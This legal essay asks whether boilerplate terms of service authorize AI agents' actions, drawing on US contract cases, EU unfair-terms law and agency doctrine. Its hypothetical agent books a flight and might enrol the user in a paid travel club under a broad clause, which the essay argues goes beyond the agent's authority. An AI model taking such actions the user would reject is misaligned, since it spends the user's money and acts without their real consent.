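# Boilerplate consent documents as authorization for AI agent actions

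## The question, and where agents meet boilerplate

Most websites and apps have standard documents that set the conditions of use. Terms of service (also called "terms of use" or "terms and conditions") set out what the user may do, what the firm may charge, who pays when something goes wrong and where disputes are resolved. A privacy policy describes what personal data the firm collects and who else receives it. Both are usually boilerplate, meaning text that one side writes and offers to everyone without negotiation.

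People who click "I agree" and then use a site themselves still make every later choice. An AI agent is a system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, signing up or sharing data, so it makes many of those choices for the user. It may also click "I agree" itself. If the user later objects to something the agent did, its provider can point to a document the user accepted months earlier. The question is whether that document gave the agent real permission to do things the user would have refused if asked plainly.

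### How people accept terms

US courts sort online agreements by what the user has to do. The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025), a federal appeals decision about a fitness subscription, describes four kinds:

- **Browsewrap**: the site treats mere use as acceptance. Courts consistently decline to enforce it.
- **Clickwrap**: the site shows its terms in a pop-up, and the user clicks a button or ticks a box to agree. Courts routinely enforce it.
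- **Scrollwrap**: the user must scroll through all the terms before the site allows the click. Courts usually enforce this too.
- **Sign-in wrap**: the site links to its terms and announces that some other step, such as signing up or pressing "Continue", counts as agreement.

Katherine Chabolla's purchase was closest to a sign-in wrap. She passed through three screens, each with a line of small grey text about the Terms of Use. Two of the three judges held that she had not agreed to the terms, and the third thought she had agreed three times.

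So the labels alone don't settle much. *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), a survey of California cases in the *Southern California Law Review*, found that courts mostly look at the facts of each screen and suggested that the four categories may be losing their usefulness. All four rely on assent, conduct that the law treats as agreement whether or not the person read anything. Even with assent, a court can refuse to enforce a term under the doctrine of unconscionability if the firm obtained it unfairly and it is unfairly one-sided.

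### Agents, principals and three situations

*Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Nancy Kim, distinguishes chatbots, which respond to prompts, from agents, which perform tasks autonomously, as a competent assistant would. SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok models, gives a more concrete list in its *Terms of Service* (2026). Its "Agentic Actions" include browsing the web, running code, sending messages, changing files and dealing with outside services such as banks.

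An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. This is usually the user, but there is often also an operator, a business that builds a product on an AI model and offers it to users, such as a travel site with a booking agent. The company that made the model may be a different firm with different terms. Loyal Agents (2026), a review of the terms for four AI products, points out that a business that builds an agent can accept duties to its customers in its own contract even where the model's maker accepts none. The airline in a booking is the other party to the deal, not a principal.

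With this many parties about, it matters who wrote a document and who accepted it. Three situations need separating.

**The agent's provider cites its own terms as the user's permission.** Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), by enabling an outside app in ChatGPT, a user "authorize[s] and instruct[s]" OpenAI to send that app relevant parts of the user's content, along with details such as country and state. SpaceXSI has a similar clause for features that connect Grok to other services. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) states that all users of the agent "have agreed" to three of the company's documents.

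**The agent accepts a third party's terms for the user.** Airlines, hotels and shops have their own terms, and AI companies mostly leave users to deal with them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the use of outside services subject to those services' terms and privacy policies. OpenAI warns users, in capitals, to enable an app only if they know and trust it and have reviewed its terms. An agent could read those terms in seconds, and most people won't read them. But the user hasn't agreed to the terms just because the agent has read them, and the user may never have seen the page.

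**Someone cites a document that another person signed.** When an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, administrators may be able to access, share and remove what employees put into it. OpenAI makes the employer responsible for obtaining "all necessary consents" from those employees. A Grok user who connects an X account agrees that SpaceXSI may import the account's post history, including posts to and from protected accounts that the user can view, even though the owners of those protected accounts take no part in the agreement.

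### A flight for under $600

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight for under $600. Under the terms of the service that runs the agent, the user authorizes it to share data with partners, accept third-party terms and enrol the user in offers. While making the booking, the agent could do any of the following:

- (A) give the airline the user's email address;
- (B) take a non-refundable fare that saves $40;
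- (C) enrol the user in a paid travel club.

Read literally, the terms cover all of these. Giving out the email address is data sharing, taking the cheaper fare means accepting the airline's conditions, and the travel club is an offer. Yet hardly anyone who asks for a flight would mind the airline having an email address, since it needs one to send the ticket, while most people would be annoyed to find themselves paying for a club. Whether the user would want the non-refundable fare depends on how firm their plans are and whether $40 is worth the risk, neither of which appears in the terms. The $600 limit doesn't help either if both fares fall under it.

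The case involves more than one of the situations above. The service would rely on its own terms for the email address and the club. For the fare, the agent also accepts the airline's terms on the user's behalf. If the user were booking for a colleague, the email address would belong to someone who had not accepted any terms.

### What AI services' terms contain now

The clause in the flight case is invented, but parts of it are fairly close to real terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on November 6, 2025, from the position of a consumer in the EU. Two annotators applied a 59-question codebook to each service, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements.

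All six services made the user solely responsible for inputs and outputs. Responsibility for outputs is odd because an output depends on the model and the provider's background instructions as well as the user's prompt, and Pandit and colleagues found no guidance in any of the terms on how a user was supposed to control it. All six also provided for sharing inputs and outputs with third parties, but only Mistral, which makes Le Chat, listed those parties in detail.

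The study coded inputs and outputs, so it has no direct finding about agents' actions. Its criticism seems to apply more strongly to them, though, because a user can read a paragraph of text before relying on it, while an agent may have finished a purchase before the user looks.

In a broader count, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026), US law professors Newman and Sawicki examined the terms of 86 products, collected between January and May 2025. In 75 of the 86, the user must indemnify the provider, which means covering its losses if someone brings a claim, and in 60 of those 75 merely using the service can trigger the duty. Only two providers promised to cover users against some copyright claims over outputs. Clauses in 73 sets of terms purport to void negligence claims, and clauses in 84 exclude or limit warranties.

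The figures on changes to the terms are probably the most relevant to the question of permission. Newman and Sawicki found that 83 of the 86 allow one party to change the terms without the other's consent, and that 47 do so without requiring meaningful notice. Even a user who read and understood everything at sign-up may have agreed to terms that no longer apply. However, their study is about copyright and disputes, and they did not count clauses that give an agent power to act.

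Those clauses have to be read on the companies' own pages. X told users in its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), posted on September 9 and effective on October 9, that they are responsible for their use of the service, including "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". According to the notice, anyone who kept using X on or after October 9 agreed to the updated terms. No click was necessary, so this form of acceptance is close to browsewrap, although most of these users already have accounts.

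Other companies allocate responsibility in much the same way:

- SpaceXSI, in terms dated October 27, 2026, makes users responsible for Agentic Actions and any resulting costs, and disclaims all liability for them as far as the law permits.
- Anthropic makes users responsible for all "Actions" that its services take for them, and warns that these may not "operate as you intended".
- OpenAI, in terms updated on November 13, 2026, makes users responsible for what its agents do, share and buy. Users must also provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences.

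In April 2026, Loyal Agents compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and classified all four as shifting risk to the user without the company expressly accepting any duty of loyalty in return.

Nearly all of this is about responsibility, not permission. A parent may have to pay for a window that a child breaks, but that doesn't mean the child was allowed to break it. OpenAI's section on agents leaves users to decide "what access, authority, and instructions" to give. On that wording, the permission comes from what the user told the agent, and the terms determine who is responsible for the result. The clause about sending data to apps is different because the user explicitly authorizes something in it. The clause in the flight case is also of this rarer type, but it is much broader.

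### Three answers

One answer is that **the document is permission**. Adults can bind themselves to terms they haven't read, and a firm with millions of users can't find out what each of them had in mind, only what they did. Judge Bybee's dissent in the Ninth Circuit's ClassPass decision takes a similar view. He counted three conspicuous notices and three acts of assent, and thought that enough to bind the customer. He was writing about an arbitration clause, but his reasoning extends easily to agents. This answer also gives developers a simple rule. But it starts to look bad in the flight case, where it allows all three actions, including the travel club. The firm could permit its agent to do even more by adding a sentence to the terms, without any change in what the user had in mind.

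The opposite answer is that **the document is never permission**, because permission requires someone who understands what they are permitting and has a real choice about it. Kang and McCosker (2026), in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, found difficult language, vague wording and no explicit commitment to granular or revocable consent across 13 platforms. They call such terms "consent-bearing documents" rather than treating them as informed-consent instruments, which is a milder position than claiming that the terms permit nothing.

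On the stronger view, the agent can still give out the email address, because the request for a flight authorizes that by itself. It can't sign the user up for the club, and whether it can buy the fare depends on what the user said about it. The view is harder to defend when the user did read the terms, or picked the service precisely because it handles routine permissions without asking, since that user's acceptance seems to give the agent some authorization.

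A middle answer is that **the document permits only what the person would expect**, which is the ordinary business of the service. The Ninth Circuit majority used related reasoning when it asked whether the purchase would lead a customer to expect an ongoing relationship with terms attached. It was testing whether a contract existed at all, so its reasoning supports this answer only by analogy. Kim would also limit the force of boilerplate, but by type of term. She would let companies set codes of conduct for their products, but not use fine print to escape liability for those products.

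Asking what the user would expect gives sensible results for the email address and the club, and leaves the fare open, which seems right. But "expect" can mean either predict or accept. If every travel site quietly enrolled its customers in a paid club, an experienced traveller would come to predict it and would still say no. If permission depended on what users predict, a firm could widen its own permission by behaving badly for long enough. To avoid that, we have to ask what the user would accept.

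### Actions the user would reject

An *action the user would reject* is one the user would refuse if someone described it plainly beforehand. A plain description of the travel club is "this signs you up for a club that charges you money", not "enrolment in partner offers". Hindsight does not count. A user who knowingly takes the non-refundable fare and then falls ill has lost money, but the agent did nothing the user would have rejected at the time.

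An action the user would reject is different from one that is bad for the user. The travel club might save a frequent flyer more than it costs, but a flyer who hates subscriptions would still reject being enrolled. Another user might want a 5 a.m. departure with two connections to save a small sum. Most people would call that a poor choice, but the agent that books it has not overstepped.

An agent that checks only for harm will get both of these wrong, signing people up for good-value clubs and balking at booking cheap, miserable flights. Someone also has to decide what is good for the user, and it may be a provider that earns a commission on the club.

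A drawback of this definition is that the agent must guess the answer to a question nobody has asked. The guess is easy for the email address and the club, but for the non-refundable fare it may be little better than chance until the agent knows whether the trip's dates could change.

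## Is the term binding? Assent and unconscionability

A provider that points to its terms after signing someone up for a travel club assumes that the terms bind the customer, which is usually but not always true. US courts first ask whether the customer and the firm made a contract at all, and then whether the disputed term is too unfair to enforce.

Most of the cases are about arbitration clauses, which move disputes from a court to a private arbitrator and often rule out class actions. Firms facing a lawsuit tend to invoke that clause first, so judges have worked out the rules in those cases. The first step, assent, matters for every other clause too, because a customer who never agreed to the document didn't agree to the part about offers.

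### What the screen has to show

Signing a paper contract generally binds people who didn't read it. Courts make an exception when the document doesn't look like a contract and nobody draws attention to its terms. In *Specht v. Netscape Commc'ns Corp* (2002), the Second Circuit applied that exception to the web. Netscape offered a free program, SmartDownload, on a page that mentioned a licence only below the "Download" button, where users had to scroll to see it. The court held that a notice on this "submerged screen" did not bind people who clicked the button without scrolling down.

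Five of the six named plaintiffs had also downloaded Netscape's browser, which displayed its licence and would not install until they clicked "Yes". Nobody disputed that they had accepted that licence, but it didn't cover SmartDownload. Contract law judges assent by outward conduct, such as clicking a "Download" button, but conduct counts as assent only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that the other party may take it that way. Clicking "Download" is therefore only a request for the program unless the page makes clear that it also signals agreement to terms.

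Twenty years later, the Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) set out the test that federal courts in California now apply. Unless the firm can show that the customer actually knew about the terms, it needs two things:

1. reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and
2. an act, such as a click, that unambiguously shows agreement to them.

The websites in *Berman* offered gift cards and free samples in exchange for contact details. Each had a large green "Continue" button with two lines of tiny grey text above it, beginning "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions". The links were underlined but in the same grey as the surrounding text. The sites failed the first part of the test because a reasonable visitor could easily miss the text. They failed the second because nothing told visitors that pressing the button meant agreeing to the terms.

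In *Chabolla*, the ClassPass case, the Ninth Circuit majority examined three screens and found the notice on each one faulty. On the first, the notice sat below a "Sign up with Facebook" button, and the majority thought that someone signing up by email would press "Continue" without looking that far down. On the second, the notice said "By signing up you agree", but the only button said "Continue". On the third, the notice said "I agree to the Terms of Use", but it was close to a line about gift cards and the button below it said "Redeem now". The majority rejected ClassPass's argument that anyone going through all three screens would understand what was happening, writing that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one".

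A court has now applied the same reasoning to an AI company. Devin Rose opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and bought a one-month SuperGrok subscription for $30 that July. He alleges that the renewal terms were unclear, that he couldn't work out how to cancel, and that the company charged him $30 a month for three more months, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026). The company, which the court calls xAI, asked for arbitration.

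On October 22, 2026, the judge in *Rose v. X.AI* refused to hold Rose to xAI's terms. The sign-up page had four buttons, with the notice of terms at the very bottom. Once Rose had chosen the second button, "Sign up with email", he "had no reason to continue reading", according to the order, quoted in Goldman (2026), *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*. The judge accepted that people opening an account would expect some terms to apply, which helped xAI, but not enough to make up for the poorly placed notice. She has not yet ruled on whether the renewals were lawful.

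Another judge in the same district had rejected the identical screen in August. In that case, *Skaggs v. X.AI*, the company also relied on a notice on the chat page, far below the box where users type. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, reports that the judge rejected that notice too. Under the terms SpaceXSI dated October 12, 2026, merely accessing and using Grok counts as agreement, which goes much further than either judge would allow.

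### Similar screens, different results

A developer cannot always tell from these cases whether a given screen works. ClassPass itself won *Blackburn v. ClassPass* in April 2026, on sign-up screens from roughly the same period as Chabolla's. The judge gave weight to a bold "Sign up" heading and to Blackburn's having created an account by logging in with Facebook. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026) points out other mismatches that the judge could have used to reach the opposite result. It also criticizes courts for repeatedly making claims about what consumers expect without citing any evidence, which seems fair.

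Courts elsewhere have split in similar ways. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), a law firm analysis, compares two appeals from this year. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, the court did not hold the customer to the terms because big red subscription buttons overshadowed the small grey link to them. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, the court held the customer to the terms because the link was blue and directly below the button, although it called the question close.

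Whether notice of the terms is conspicuous enough depends on the type of transaction as well as the page design. In *Cody v. Jill Acquisition* (2025), a woman bought clothes through a guest checkout with a layout comparable to others that courts had accepted. The notice still wasn't conspicuous enough for her because, as Proskauer explains, a guest has less reason to expect a lasting relationship with terms attached. An agent that makes a single purchase from a shop would look more like a guest than a member, though whether its click counts as the user's is a separate question.

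A plain "I agree" button mostly avoids these difficulties. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, a case about a financial app, a 2019 screen with a "Continue" button did not bind the plaintiffs. Two of them later clicked "I agree" on an updated version, and the court paused their claims for arbitration. The third, who had seen only the old screen, could continue in court. A New York federal court accepted less than "I agree" when it held a user of X to revised terms partly because he had pressed "Got It" on a pop-up. Goldman doubts that the button signalled agreement, and thinks a competent lawyer might have won the point for the user, who was representing himself.

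All of this concerns whether people could see that terms existed and has little to do with whether they understood them. The website in Berman could have fixed its button problem by adding a sentence saying that a click meant agreement. If a travel site turns its terms link blue and moves it above the button, the terms will probably bind its customers, even though they will know no more about the travel club than before.

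Even a clear click does not always make a clause enforceable. In *Trimble v. Entrata* (August 2026), tenants had to tick a box before paying rent online. An appeals court still refused to enforce the arbitration clause, because the company could rewrite it at any time and bind tenants to the new version as soon as they visited the site. Under Maryland law, a promise that one side can escape at will does not count as a promise. Most AI companies also reserve a right to change their terms, so they may face the same objection. However, other states treat such clauses differently, and a firm that gives proper notice of changes is in a much stronger position.

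### Terms too unfair to enforce

Even when there is a contract, a customer can argue that a term is unconscionable. The standard US statement of the doctrine is section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods that nearly every state has adopted. It lets a judge refuse to enforce a contract that was unconscionable when the parties made it, remove the offending clause, or limit how the clause applies. Courts also apply the doctrine to many other kinds of contracts. Judges have had to define "unconscionable" themselves because the code doesn't.

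The best-known unconscionability case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965). Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from a store in Washington, DC. The contracts spread each payment across all her purchases, so she owned none of them until she had paid for all of them. In 1962 the store sold her a stereo for $514.95, knowing that she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month. When she fell behind on her payments, the store tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957.

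The appeals court described unconscionability as an absence of meaningful choice for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back to the trial court for further findings on whether Williams's contracts met this standard. Lawyers now call the first part *procedural* unconscionability and the second *substantive* unconscionability. The substantive part concerns what the term does, and the procedural part concerns how the firm obtained agreement, including whether the customer could negotiate or go elsewhere and whether the term was hidden.

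To find a term unconscionable, California courts require both unfair procedure and one-sided terms, but not in equal amounts, as the law firm Benesch notes. Under the sliding scale in the state supreme court's *Armendariz* decision (2000), the more one-sided a term is, the less evidence of unfair procedure a customer needs, and vice versa. A take-it-or-leave-it standard form typically counts as slightly unfair procedure, but a court that finds no other procedural unfairness will want to see a very harsh term. Firms often let customers opt out of arbitration partly to weaken the procedural argument. xAI's clause gave users 30 days to opt out by email.

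The Ninth Circuit's *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment* (2024) illustrates both procedural and substantive unconscionability. Ticket buyers accused Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster of anticompetitive practices, and the companies replied that Ticketmaster's terms required any claim to be arbitrated by New Era ADR, a new arbitration provider. Procedurally, the buyers had little choice because Ticketmaster was the only seller for many concerts. Changes to the terms took effect as soon as Ticketmaster posted them, and using the site again counted as acceptance. The law firm MSK's *Heckman v. Live Nation* explains that the arbitration provision also applied to every earlier ticket purchase.

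The substantive unconscionability lay in New Era's rules for handling many claims at once. Decisions in a few test cases could govern the claims of buyers who had taken no part in them, and the rules gave buyers little ability to obtain evidence from the company. The court called the rules "dense, convoluted and internally contradictory" (quoted in Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look*, 2024) and refused to enforce the arbitration agreement.

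How far *Heckman* extends is disputed. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024), written from the companies' side, calls the decision flawed but also narrow, because it depends on rules that few other firms use. The decision does look narrow, since *Heckman* involved an unusual amount of both procedural and substantive unfairness. In *Hoover*, for instance, the court upheld an arbitration clause that applied new terms to old disputes, where users had seen the new terms and clicked "I agree". But courts have rejected other clauses. Fisher Phillips' *Recent Court Wins Show How Well-Built Website Terms Can Defeat Class Actions* reports that in *Rios v. HRB Digital*, a California federal court found opt-out and mass-arbitration provisions that were hard to find and could delay claims for years, and struck down the whole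 clause instead of removing only those provisions.

### Two other ways to police unfair terms

European law gives much less weight to a consumer's click on "I agree". Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a consumer term that was not individually negotiated is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, and the rest of the contract remains in force if it can operate without that term. The consumer doesn't have to show that the firm hid the term or that no other seller was available.

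The EU's Court of Justice gave "good faith" a fairly practical meaning in *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage. National courts must ask whether a firm dealing fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume that they would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. This is close to asking whether the user would reject the term. An annex to the directive lists terms that may be unfair, including ones that bind consumers to conditions they had no real chance to see beforehand. The main limit is that courts can't use the test to review the price or the main subject of the deal if the firm has stated these in plain language.

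The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of US law influence judges, took another approach in its *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*, approved in 2022. It lets firms adopt standard terms fairly easily, if the consumer agreed to the transaction after reasonable notice of the terms and a chance to review them. In return, it relies on unconscionability and rules against deception to catch bad terms afterwards. The reasoning is that nobody will read the terms anyway, so making them more visible would achieve little, and judges should concentrate on their content.

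Critics think this bargain favours companies over consumers. Easy acceptance applies to every customer, whereas courts review a term only if somebody brings a case. Boyack's *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms* traces a move from early scepticism about take-it-or-leave-it contracts to what she calls the Restatement's liberal approach to forming them. She argues that most courts now presume a company's standard terms are the contract, unless a term is shockingly unfair, and that treating those terms as mutually chosen strains contract theory.

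### What people agree to when they don't read

That theory matters for agents because "the user agreed to it" can mean several things. Karl Llewellyn, who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, gave an influential account in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He thought that people specifically agree to the few terms they bargain over (the "dickered" terms) and to the general type of transaction. They give a "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, provided that it is not unreasonable or indecent and doesn't undercut the dickered terms.

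In the flight case, the dickered terms are the destination and a price under $600. The airline's rules on baggage and late check-in come under the blanket assent. A clause that lets the agent spend $650 would fall outside that assent because it contradicts the user's price limit.

Section 211(3) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, published by the American Law Institute in 1981, turns a similar idea into a rule. A term is not part of the agreement if the firm that wrote the form has reason to believe that the customer would not have agreed had they known about the term. Under the official comments, a firm may have such a reason when a term is bizarre or oppressive, or defeats the main purpose of the deal.

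Section 211(3) is the closest thing in this area of law to the idea of an action the user would reject. Both depend on what someone would have said if they had known. But the section applies to terms, not individual actions, and depends on what the firm had reason to believe, which may be rather general. A company with a million customers knows roughly what most of them dislike, while an agent talking to one of them may know that this customer has just cancelled three subscriptions. Few US courts apply the section. Arizona is the main exception, and its cases are mostly about insurance.

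#### Barnett's envelope

The contract theorist Randy Barnett offers probably the best defence of the view that people can really consent to terms they haven't read, in *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002). He asks readers to imagine promising a friend to do whatever the friend has written on a paper in a sealed envelope. The promise may be unwise, but it's still a promise. He argues that clicking "I agree" works the same way. The customer chooses to accept terms unseen, usually because reading them isn't worth the time, and a law that ignored this choice would treat adults as incapable of making it.

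Barnett thinks there are limits to what the envelope can contain. If the act written on the paper were murder or suicide, nobody would suppose that the promise covered it. Similarly, he argues that consent to a form contract doesn't cover radically unexpected terms, and he treats section 211(3) as a way of expressing this limit.

#### Radin and Kar's replies

In *Boilerplate* (2013), Margaret Jane Radin argues that people who don't know they are giving up a right, or don't know they had it, are not consenting to lose it. In her view, "sheer ignorance" is the opposite of agreement, and calling it consent degrades the idea of contract. She also objects on political grounds that legislatures give people rights, such as access to a court, and a firm can delete them for millions of customers at once by adding a paragraph to a form.

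In *Pseudo-Contract and Shared Meaning Analysis* (2019), Radin and Robin Kar go further and ask what the two sides actually communicated. Ordinary conversation depends on the assumption that people say what is relevant and don't bury it. On their account, if a firm tells a customer "flights from $500" and then links to 10,000 words of terms, not all of those words become part of a shared agreement. They call whatever the two sides did not actually communicate "pseudo-contract", and argue that courts should not enforce it as if it were a contract. They think courts gradually came to do so by stretching rules made for short paper forms to cover digital text of almost any length.

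Barnett can reply that customers who click "I agree" do communicate acceptance of the rest of the terms, whatever those are. This is fairly convincing for terms people would expect, such as a refund policy. It is less convincing for a clause that hardly anyone imagines is there, and Barnett has already conceded the point for such clauses. The two sides therefore disagree much more about ordinary boilerplate than about unwelcome surprises, and a court following either would doubt that a hidden club membership is binding.

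#### A streaming trial and a restaurant meal

A 2024 dispute shows how broadly a firm may try to apply an ordinary term. Kanokporn Tangsuan, a New York doctor, died in October 2023 of an allergic reaction after eating at a restaurant in Disney Springs, part of Walt Disney World in Florida. Her husband, Jeffrey Piccolo, sued the restaurant and Disney, alleging that staff had repeatedly assured the couple that her food would be free of allergens.

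Disney asked the court to send the case to arbitration because Piccolo had signed up for a trial of the Disney+ streaming service in 2019, and its terms required arbitration of disputes with the company. Disney also relied on the terms he accepted when buying theme-park tickets on its website in 2023. After a public backlash in August 2024, Disney withdrew the argument before any judge had ruled on it and agreed to let the case proceed in court.

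The episode shows the difference between accepting a clause and accepting a particular use of it, though without a ruling it isn't evidence of what the law allows. Piccolo may well have accepted an arbitration clause, and a subscriber who thought about it might expect one to cover a dispute over a monthly charge. Hardly anyone starting a streaming trial would expect it to cover a death in a restaurant four years later. On Llewellyn's account, the subscriber's blanket assent covers only terms that fit the type of transaction, which here was a television subscription. A similar problem arises each time an AI agent relies on a broad data-sharing clause to use data in a new way.

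### Does boilerplate make things cheaper?

Economists defend boilerplate on grounds that don't depend on consent. Negotiating with every customer would be very expensive, and standard terms let a firm predict its costs. If sellers compete, they will pass on some of the savings as lower prices. The US Supreme Court used this argument in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), when it enforced a clause on a cruise ticket requiring passengers to sue in Florida. It reasoned that passengers benefit through lower fares.

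Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner added in 2006 that a harsh term may protect a firm against the few customers who would abuse a generous one. A hotel that reserves the right to refuse every refund may still give refunds to most people who ask politely, because it cares about its reputation, and enforce the strict rule only against cheats. Most customers are then treated better than the written terms suggest.

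These arguments work best for terms that customers can compare, and most people compare only prices. Russell Korobkin argued in 2003 that sellers have reason to offer good value on features that buyers notice and poor value on those they don't. A firm that improves a clause nobody reads bears the cost without winning any customers. Boyack adds that online terms cost nothing to lengthen, whereas longer printed terms used more paper. Agents might help if they read the terms and tell users that the cheaper site charges $90 for changing a name. Firms would then have a reason to compete on the change fee as well.

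The economic defence is hard to apply to the travel club. The club's fees might well subsidise cheaper flights, but the subsidy would come from customers who didn't notice they had joined and go partly to those who noticed and cancelled. The defence also depends on the firm applying its strict terms with some restraint, as the hotel does, so it doesn't cover an agent that uses every power in the document whenever it can.

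### The travel-club clause in court

Suppose the user of the booking service finds a charge of $15 a month and refuses to pay. Whether the clause binds them depends first on the sign-up screen. A California court may well find no contract if the service asked for an email address and put "by continuing you agree to our terms" in pale grey at the bottom of the page. It will almost certainly find one if the screen had a box marked "I agree to the Terms of Service" next to a clear link, and there is no reason to expect the service to choose the less visible notice.

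If the court finds no contract, the agent loses only the extra permissions in the document. The request for a flight still authorizes whatever it would by itself, such as giving the airline an email address.

A user who ticked the box would next argue that the term is unconscionable. The procedural argument is promising because the service wrote the terms alone, and a power to enrol customers in paid clubs is an unwelcome surprise in the middle of them. The substantive argument is less certain. If the club costs $15 a month and anyone can cancel with one click, a judge might find the clause annoying but not unconscionable. The clause would be much easier to strike down if the club locked customers in for a year at $60 a month.

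The user might do better with a simpler argument about what the words mean. Courts tend to read unclear standard terms against the firm that wrote them, and "enrol the user in offers" could easily mean only free offers. In Arizona, the user could try section 211(3), since any travel site has reason to believe customers would object to automatic club membership. In the EU, the service would have to show that customers would have agreed to it in a negotiation, which seems difficult.

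Other laws deal with this kind of charge directly. The US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires firms that sell automatically renewing plans online to disclose the important terms clearly and obtain express informed consent before they charge anyone. Chabolla sued under a California law on automatic renewals. EU law requires express consent to any extra payment on top of the main price, and a pre-ticked box does not count. A clause deep in the terms seems unlikely to satisfy any of these rules, even if it is enforceable under contract law.

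So the user has a good chance of getting the money back, though the reason may have little to do with unconscionability. The result could change with the state, the design of the screen and the price of the club.

### Using the doctrine to guide an agent

An agent could apply these tests itself and act on a clause only if a court would enforce it. That would be better than obeying the clause blindly, but it has several weaknesses as a main rule.

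Court rulings come too late for an agent, which has to choose before the charge appears, when it can still avoid the problem by asking a short question. ClassPass started charging Katherine Chabolla again in 2021, she sued in 2023, and the appeals court decided in February 2025 that she hadn't agreed to arbitrate. That decision settled only where she could bring her complaint. Most people with a $15 charge will never sue, so courts see only a small share of the clauses that customers would object to. A firm can also fix its consent screen after losing, as SpaceXSI could after the Grok cases.

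Another difficulty is that courts mainly judge a contract's terms rather than each action an agent takes under them. The flight service's clause on sharing data with partners would cover both sending an email address to the airline and sending the user's whole travel history to a hotel chain for marketing. A judge can find the clause acceptable without finding that the user would accept both uses. Section 2-302 lets a court limit how a clause applies, but it directs the court to consider the time the contract was made, which may be long before anyone thought of the second use.

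The standard for enforceability is also low, and many terms that people dislike meet it, including many non-refundable fares, change fees and arbitration clauses. The non-refundable fare that saves $40 in the flight case would almost certainly survive any challenge. But a user whose sister may go into labour that week would still refuse it if the agent mentioned it. Because no court will help that user afterwards, it is more important for the agent to ask before booking.

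An agent has a strong reason not to rely on a clause that would probably fail in court, but a clause's enforceability shows only that the firm can probably defend itself, and very little about what the customer wants. In *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (February 2026), described by Proskauer, a man caught up in a cryptocurrency scam accepted the terms on a Bitcoin machine before making his payments. A federal court held that he had agreed to the terms and sent his case to arbitration. An agent helping him at the machine would have had the same valid acceptance to rely on, but should still have stopped him from sending the money.

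## Does a binding term give the agent authority?

Even if the travel-club clause survives every challenge and the user owes $15 a month, that doesn't mean the agent had permission to enrol them. The law has long separated these two matters for human agents. If a firm sends its office manager to buy a cheap laptop and she orders the most expensive one in the shop, the firm may well have to pay the shop. It can then try to recover the difference from her, because she had no right to spend that much.

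A user can be liable for an act they never permitted. Agency law, which deals with people who act for others, sets the rules on when a human agent has permission.

### What a human agent may do

US courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose main sections appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under section 2.01, a human agent has *actual authority* to do something if, when they act, they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to do it. That belief must fit the principal's "manifestations", meaning what the principal has said or done.

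Section 2.02, reproduced in the free law-school text *Agency* (Open Casebook, 2025), gives an agent authority to do whatever the principal asked for or implied, plus acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. For example, a driver who agrees to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. If the human agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand it to mean in context.

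The user clicked "I agree," so the terms are some evidence of what the user wants. But the provider wrote them, the user accepted them to get an account, and anyone who runs such a service knows that few users read as far as a clause about enrolling people in offers. A reasonable human assistant who knew all this wouldn't conclude that the user wanted to be enrolled, even though a provider could argue that the clause is a very clear manifestation of that wish.

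Under section 3.09, a human agent's authority also ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Section 3.10 generally lets the principal revoke authority by telling the agent, whatever their contract provides. If a user accepted the terms in January and writes "just the flight, no extras" in June, the AI agent has no authority to add a club, even though the contract hasn't changed.

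*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes the human agent's job as interpreting instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, calls such an agent an extension of the principal. Some other fiduciaries (people with a legal duty of loyalty) instead follow their own judgment of the person's best interests. On DeMott's view, a travel agent should book the flight a client wants, even if the agent thinks it's a terrible idea.

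#### Terms that come with a purchase

Anyone who buys things for someone else has to accept sellers' terms, and courts can treat authority to buy as including authority to accept those terms. In *Dye v. Tamko Building Products* (2018), homeowners hired roofers, who ordered and opened packages of shingles with an arbitration clause printed on the wrapping. The Eleventh Circuit held the homeowners to the clause because the roofers' authority to buy and install shingles included authority to accept the terms of the purchase. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) notes that the court drew on the official comments to section 2.02.

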